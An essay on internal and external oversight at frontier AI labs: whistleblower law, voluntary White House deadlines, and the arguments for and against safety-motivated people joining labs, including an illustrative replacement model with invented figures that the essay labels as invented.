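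Bank supervision seems to have reduced risk despite its flaws. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the supervisors' time, so Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared them with similar banks that were not among the largest in their districts. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

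Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments at AI labs "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. A METR assessor has even less power than a bank supervisor to insist on a fix.

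### Protection for people who speak

An assessor is more useful if employees can talk without losing their jobs. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

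The law's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so someone who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. The law also doesn't list journalists or outside assessors among the people employees can tell, so an employee who took a concern to METR without permission would have to rely on other laws. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

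The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, since it covers workers in general, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they have good reason to believe that danger is imminent. But a worker must be reporting a breach of the Act, and a lab can do something dangerous without breaching it. Most frontier lab staff also work outside the EU, in California or London. In Britain, a 1998 law protects workers who report a likely danger to health or safety, and it makes agreements that forbid such reports unenforceable.

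Employees can have a legal right to speak up without knowing whether their own managers welcome bad news. Stelling and colleagues included risk culture in their assessment, but they scored companies' written commitments, which they warned may not match practice. A lab could publish an excellent policy on speaking up while its staff learn to keep quiet. To detect this, an assessor would need to survey employees in confidence, as Boeing did once with its engineers, and repeat the survey every year. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could at least check whether the written procedure existed in practice.

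### The White House deadlines

The White House deadlines for the six companies that signed its AI accord cover internal oversight as well as outside auditors. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, which should keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

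The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, as Stan points out. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The White House's published commitments don't give the internal team a veto or protect its members from dismissal. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety teams, and both linked their embedded assessors to the accord, so they may have little new to do. The board reviews could be more useful, because they would give directors a regular occasion to ask what the safety team found and how managers responded.

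### Which powers have cost a lab something

The formal powers that have clearly delayed a lab's work were held mostly by people well below the board. OpenAI abandoned a training run in September, after it had made a rule that on-call staff should pause a run unless they can quickly show that an alert is false. A threshold in Anthropic's framework led the company to build costly safeguards in 2025. In both cases someone had written the rule before the argument began, and the people applying it didn't have to persuade executives that this particular model was worth delaying. But the same executives can rewrite the rule when it becomes too expensive.

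The two state attorneys general also forced OpenAI to guarantee its safety committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI can't withdraw a promise to state officials as quietly as it can revise its own framework. It is still unknown whether the committee will use that power against a profitable model.

A body that cannot enforce its decisions on its own may not even learn that someone has ignored it. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without the board's approval. The tests became widely known only in 2024, after Kokotajlo described them to The New York Times. Microsoft denied his account, then confirmed it.

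## What difference does one more safety-motivated hire make?

Somebody has to fill the posts that carry formal powers, and the ordinary research posts below them. A person with a job offer from a lab can decide whether to join its safety staff, but not how many safety staff it employs. They therefore need to compare the lab with them in the post to the lab with whoever would otherwise be hired.

The best-known advice on this choice is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers. The recommendation in the latest version, which dates mostly from August 2024, is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

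### Arguments for joining

The clearest advantage of working at a frontier lab is access. 80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. But a researcher who collected the arguments on both sides before joining a lab's safety team conceded that most promising research programmes had started elsewhere. One is AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, which Redwood Research pioneered. Joe Rogero, who advises against working at a frontier lab whenever a software engineer asks him, argues that anyone good enough to get such a job could do good research somewhere else. Access therefore matters most for work that needs unreleased models, and less for developing new ideas.

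Influence over the lab's decisions is a weaker reason to join, and 80,000 Hours thinks it probably shouldn't be a major one. Rogero asks whether one person could slow the development of superhuman AI. He says a newcomer would have to reach a position of influence, avoid being captured on the way, push the company against its commercial incentives, and survive the backlash. He thinks people have already tried this and lost. Anthropic's month-long freeze on new training tasks in April 2026 shows that staff can win smaller changes that are still a substantial sacrifice for the lab. Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that a lab is well placed to share evidence of danger and support regulation, but he is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing so at a significant commercial cost.

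The third argument is that if a safety-motivated person refused the post, someone less concerned would take it. Halberstadt (2026) says in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that labs have plenty of talented applicants, so a refusal won't slow them down. The replacement would be just as able but wouldn't care about extinction, and would work on whatever helped release the current model. A commenter replied that if the replacements are that good, worried people should leave the jobs to them and go to outside organizations that need people who care. The commenter doubted the premise, though, because some alignment posts at leading labs seem to stay empty or go to noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that the advice was for people who would otherwise do ordinary software work.

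This argument is easy to apply selectively. If someone else would do the safety job anyway, someone else would also do the capabilities job, and the same reasoning would excuse joining any team. Halberstadt admits to having no clear-cut answer. 80,000 Hours considers replaceability a weak excuse for harmful work, since a job offer is evidence that the lab expects the applicant to do better than the next candidate. High salaries also suggest that labs are short of talent. This evidence also strengthens the case for useful work, since someone who is hard to replace makes more difference whether the job is helpful or harmful.

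### Arguments against joining

80,000 Hours thinks the main objection to working at a frontier lab is that the great majority of jobs there help build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. It makes an exception for some safety, policy and security jobs, because it guesses that their benefits often outweigh this harm. Rogero makes no exception, because he thinks most of the labs' safety work enables or excuses further scaling without addressing the hard problems.

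Past safety research has sped up capabilities by a disputed amount, but one hire is responsible only for what they add beyond what the person hired in their place would have added. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one person adds very little even in capabilities work, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, and one more would increase the total by only 1/6,000. That estimate is too low for frontier labs, since they don't hire average authors, and the small group that studied scaling laws had a far larger effect than its size would suggest.

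In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) worries mainly that people who join the labs lose their independence. She thinks joining made some sense when the labs were small, but that one worried person can't influence a company of 1,000 people, and "the influence goes entirely the other way." Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that inevitable corruption didn't match his impression of people at the labs. Neither offered data, and lab employees have made too few public statements to settle the question, though several long-serving employees are still frightened.

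Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, describes such self-deception in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He says he played down the dangers for years so that he could keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor at the time, so people can deceive themselves without a lab's salary or colleagues. Bengio accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he asks those who put safety first to leave. He is also recruiting for his own nonprofit, LawZero.

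Elmore's stronger point is that people who work for labs, hope to do so or have friends there may avoid criticizing them in public. Cotton-Barratt answered that lab experience can also give critics more expertise and lead others to take them more seriously. Carlsmith agreed on rules for his public writing with Anthropic before he joined. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If this arrangement failed, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. Most applicants have less bargaining power than a well-known philosopher, but they can at least ask for the rules in writing.

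Remmelt Ellen, who complained to 80,000 Hours about the lab jobs it advertised, argues that safety staff lend the labs credibility and that this helps them recruit. Fortune (2024) gives the recruiting claim some support. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, it suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become increasingly important in the competition for talent. A single hire can add much to a lab's reputation only if that person is famous. Carlsmith tried to limit the credibility he lent Anthropic by publishing his disagreements with it, but people who hear only that he works there won't know about them.

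A worried employee could also raise an alarm, but Rogero doubts that a newcomer could do this well. Labs will probably restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and may wait too long for the right moment. There may also be no single event that outsiders would recognize as proof of danger. To address this last problem, Ellen suggests that employees report bad practices now, after consulting a lawyer, rather than wait for a clear sign of extinction risk. Daniel Kokotajlo's disclosures about OpenAI's contracts and product testing support this, because reporters could check them without proof that a catastrophe was near.

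### An illustrative model

These arguments are about different quantities, and a simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose that one unit could measure how much a person's work reduces risk in a year. The yearly effect of taking the job would then be:

Net effect = (hire's safety output inside − replacement's) + what the replacement then does elsewhere − what the hire would have done outside − added spillover

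Suppose the hire would produce 10 units of useful work inside the lab and the replacement would produce 7. If the hire takes the job, the replacement produces 2 units elsewhere, and the hire gives up outside work worth 4. With no added spillover, the world is better off by (10 − 7) + 2 − 4 − 0 = 1 unit, even though the hire produces 10.

Now suppose the lab gradually absorbs the hire, whose output falls by 20% a year, from 10 in the first year to 8 in the second and 6.4 in the third. That averages 8.13, and the net effect becomes −0.87 if the replacement's output would have stayed constant. But the replacement would have worked under the same pressures. If their output would also have fallen by 20% a year, it would have averaged 5.69, and the net effect is +0.44. Absorption is therefore a weaker argument against joining if it would have happened to anyone in the job.

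All the figures in the table are invented, and added spillover is zero throughout.

| Case | Hire inside | Replacement inside | Replacement elsewhere | Hire outside | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 7 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| Only the hire's output falls | 8.13 | 7 | 2 | 4 | −0.87 |
| The replacement's would have fallen too | 8.13 | 5.69 | 2 | 4 | +0.44 |
| The post would have stayed empty | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +6 |
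| The replacement is the hire's equal everywhere | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The hire would otherwise do ordinary software work, and so would the replacement | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| The lab's safety work does harm | −10 | −7 | 2 | 4 | −5 |

The last row is close to Rogero's view. If safety work mainly helps a lab keep scaling, a more able hire makes things worse. Someone with that view and someone with Halberstadt's could agree about who the replacement would be and still disagree about whether taking the job would help.

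In the starting case, 1 unit of added spillover would cancel the benefit, and so would a decline of a little over 10% a year in the hire's output. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but the labs know who came second for each post and how long it stayed empty. Researchers could compare what people did after narrowly getting or narrowly missing a safety job. They would still have to judge how much a year of interpretability research reduces risk compared with a year of testing models at a nonprofit.

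Safety-motivated people probably have better options outside the labs than they used to. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, which now has staff inside labs (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). Bengio says the Canadian and German governments have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. With more jobs of this kind, a hire gives up more by joining a lab, but rejected applicants also have somewhere useful to go.

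### Role, seniority, team and lab

A hire's effect probably depends most on the job. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft helps however responsible the company is, but that communications work helps only if the company itself does good. It recommends avoiding jobs in capabilities research, sales or fundraising unless the applicant greatly trusts the lab's leaders. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles, so someone can end up in a different job from the one they had considered.

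A junior researcher mostly speeds up a programme that somebody else chose, and an equally skilled replacement would do much the same. A senior researcher has more say over what a team studies, so their concern about catastrophe affects the work more. But they may also give up more by joining, because they might otherwise lead an outside organization. A hire's work can also improve safety at other labs if the team publishes its methods.

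Advisers disagree about whether safety-motivated people should join a careful lab or a careless one. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a careless lab where only ten employees are concerned about misaligned AI. They might get 3% of the lab's computing power, and colleagues would reverse any measure that made their own work harder. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, thinks such a group could still substantially reduce the risk, and he usually advises people not to leave a lab that has very few safety staff. He thinks one more safety-motivated person matters much less at Anthropic, where many people would try to introduce reasonable safeguards.

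One commenter replied that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unchanged. They thought 0.3% of the computing power was more likely, and expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random. 80,000 Hours also leans away from Shlegeris's view, recommending labs that acknowledge the risks and have teams working on them. If a safety-motivated candidate turned down a job at a careless lab, the lab would probably hire someone who does little for safety, but it would also let the safety-motivated candidate do less if they joined. A very persistent and politically skilled person might do more good there, but most people would probably do more good at a lab whose managers want safety work.

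### When many people make the same choice

The model assumes that everyone else's choices stay the same, which is false if many people act on the same argument. Suppose a lab has 50 safety posts and 60 able, worried applicants. If one refuses, another takes the post, so each could truthfully say that their own refusal would make no difference. But if 50 refuse, only ten are left, and the lab must fill the other 40 posts with less suitable people or leave them empty.

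Elmore expected almost nothing to change at the labs if their safety-minded staff left en masse. Another commenter found this hard to reconcile with how much the labs pay these employees. A third suggested that they might be helping to build profitable AI without making the company any more careful. A mass departure would test this, but it wouldn't show how much one hire matters, because people can do things together that none can do alone. A large enough group may change a team's habits, and executives take a threat to resign more seriously when it comes from many people.

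Hiring many safety-motivated people also weakens the groups outside the labs. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticize the company, but he joined anyway. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (2026), Raymond Douglas argues that funding, status and job prospects all pull people towards cooperating with labs and away from pressuring them publicly. He says junior researchers tend to be cautious about criticizing labs. Much of his evidence is impressions and things he has heard, but he also points out that the chief executive of the field's largest funder and the head of one of its research teams (Carlsmith) both left for Anthropic. Williams goes further in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), arguing that the movement many of these people come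 from can no longer lead the opposition to the companies.

The best number of insiders also depends on how the AI race goes. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the idea that worried staff must quit whatever anyone else does. He would prefer a global pause, but if governments can't agree on one, he wants the careful companies to stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead for alignment research. That plan needs good alignment teams inside those companies. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply on Vitalik Buterin's blog, objects that in practice this means accelerating, because a company must hurry to gain the lead it hopes to use. The more likely people think a pause is, the more reason they have to work outside the labs rather than inside. A movement unsure whether a pause will happen would want some people in each place, but nobody assigns them.

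### Safeguards against drift

People who join a lab often plan precautions against being changed by it. The main proposals are to keep friends and advisers outside the company, write down conditions for leaving, and build savings or limit equity. No published study appears to have tested any of these on lab staff, so the evidence comes from other settings.

80,000 Hours most strongly recommends keeping contacts outside the lab, and warns against a social life made up entirely of people whose incomes depend on it. The research on law students gives this some support, though it couldn't separate the effect of outside contacts from the commitment of the students who formed them. If Douglas is right about the field, an adviser who hopes to work at a lab is a poor choice. A better adviser would have no stake in the answer and would have agreed beforehand to ask awkward questions.

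Written conditions have some experimental support, though not from studies of careers. In a 1992 study, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who set a minimum target in advance put less money into a failing product. Halberstadt wants new hires to publish their red lines so that friends can hold them to account. A commenter on Elmore's post also suggested yellow lines, at which someone would seriously reconsider staying. Both work best if other people can tell when a line has been crossed. "I will leave if the lab releases a model before finishing the tests it promised" is easier to check than "I will leave if the lab becomes reckless," which a hire can keep reinterpreting. A hire can still rewrite the condition, as labs have rewritten their frameworks, but a friend with a dated copy would notice.

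Savings mainly protect an employee's ability to leave. The commenter on Elmore's post suggested living well below a lab salary, and Carlsmith planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave. The law school experiment with tuition waivers suggests that feeling free of debt can affect career choices, but it doesn't show that savings keep anyone's judgement unbiased.

The argument for refusing equity is stronger than the evidence that it works. Refusing equity removes an obvious conflict of interest in a way outsiders can see. But in the negotiation experiments, agents on a fixed fee were still biased towards their own side, so giving up shares wouldn't remove the influence of the job itself. When readers pressed Carlsmith on this, he said he would accept Anthropic's equity for now, partly because he could give some of the money away, and would keep reconsidering. An Anthropic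 employee in the same discussion had legally pledged half of their shares to charity. A pledge reduces the personal gain, but the donor still has more to give if the company's value rises.

These precautions would not stop a lab from absorbing someone whose beliefs never change. 80,000 Hours advises employees to notice when their role no longer has the effect they wanted. A hire could do this easily by writing down in the first week what the job is supposed to achieve, then asking someone outside the lab every six months to compare that with the hire's actual work.
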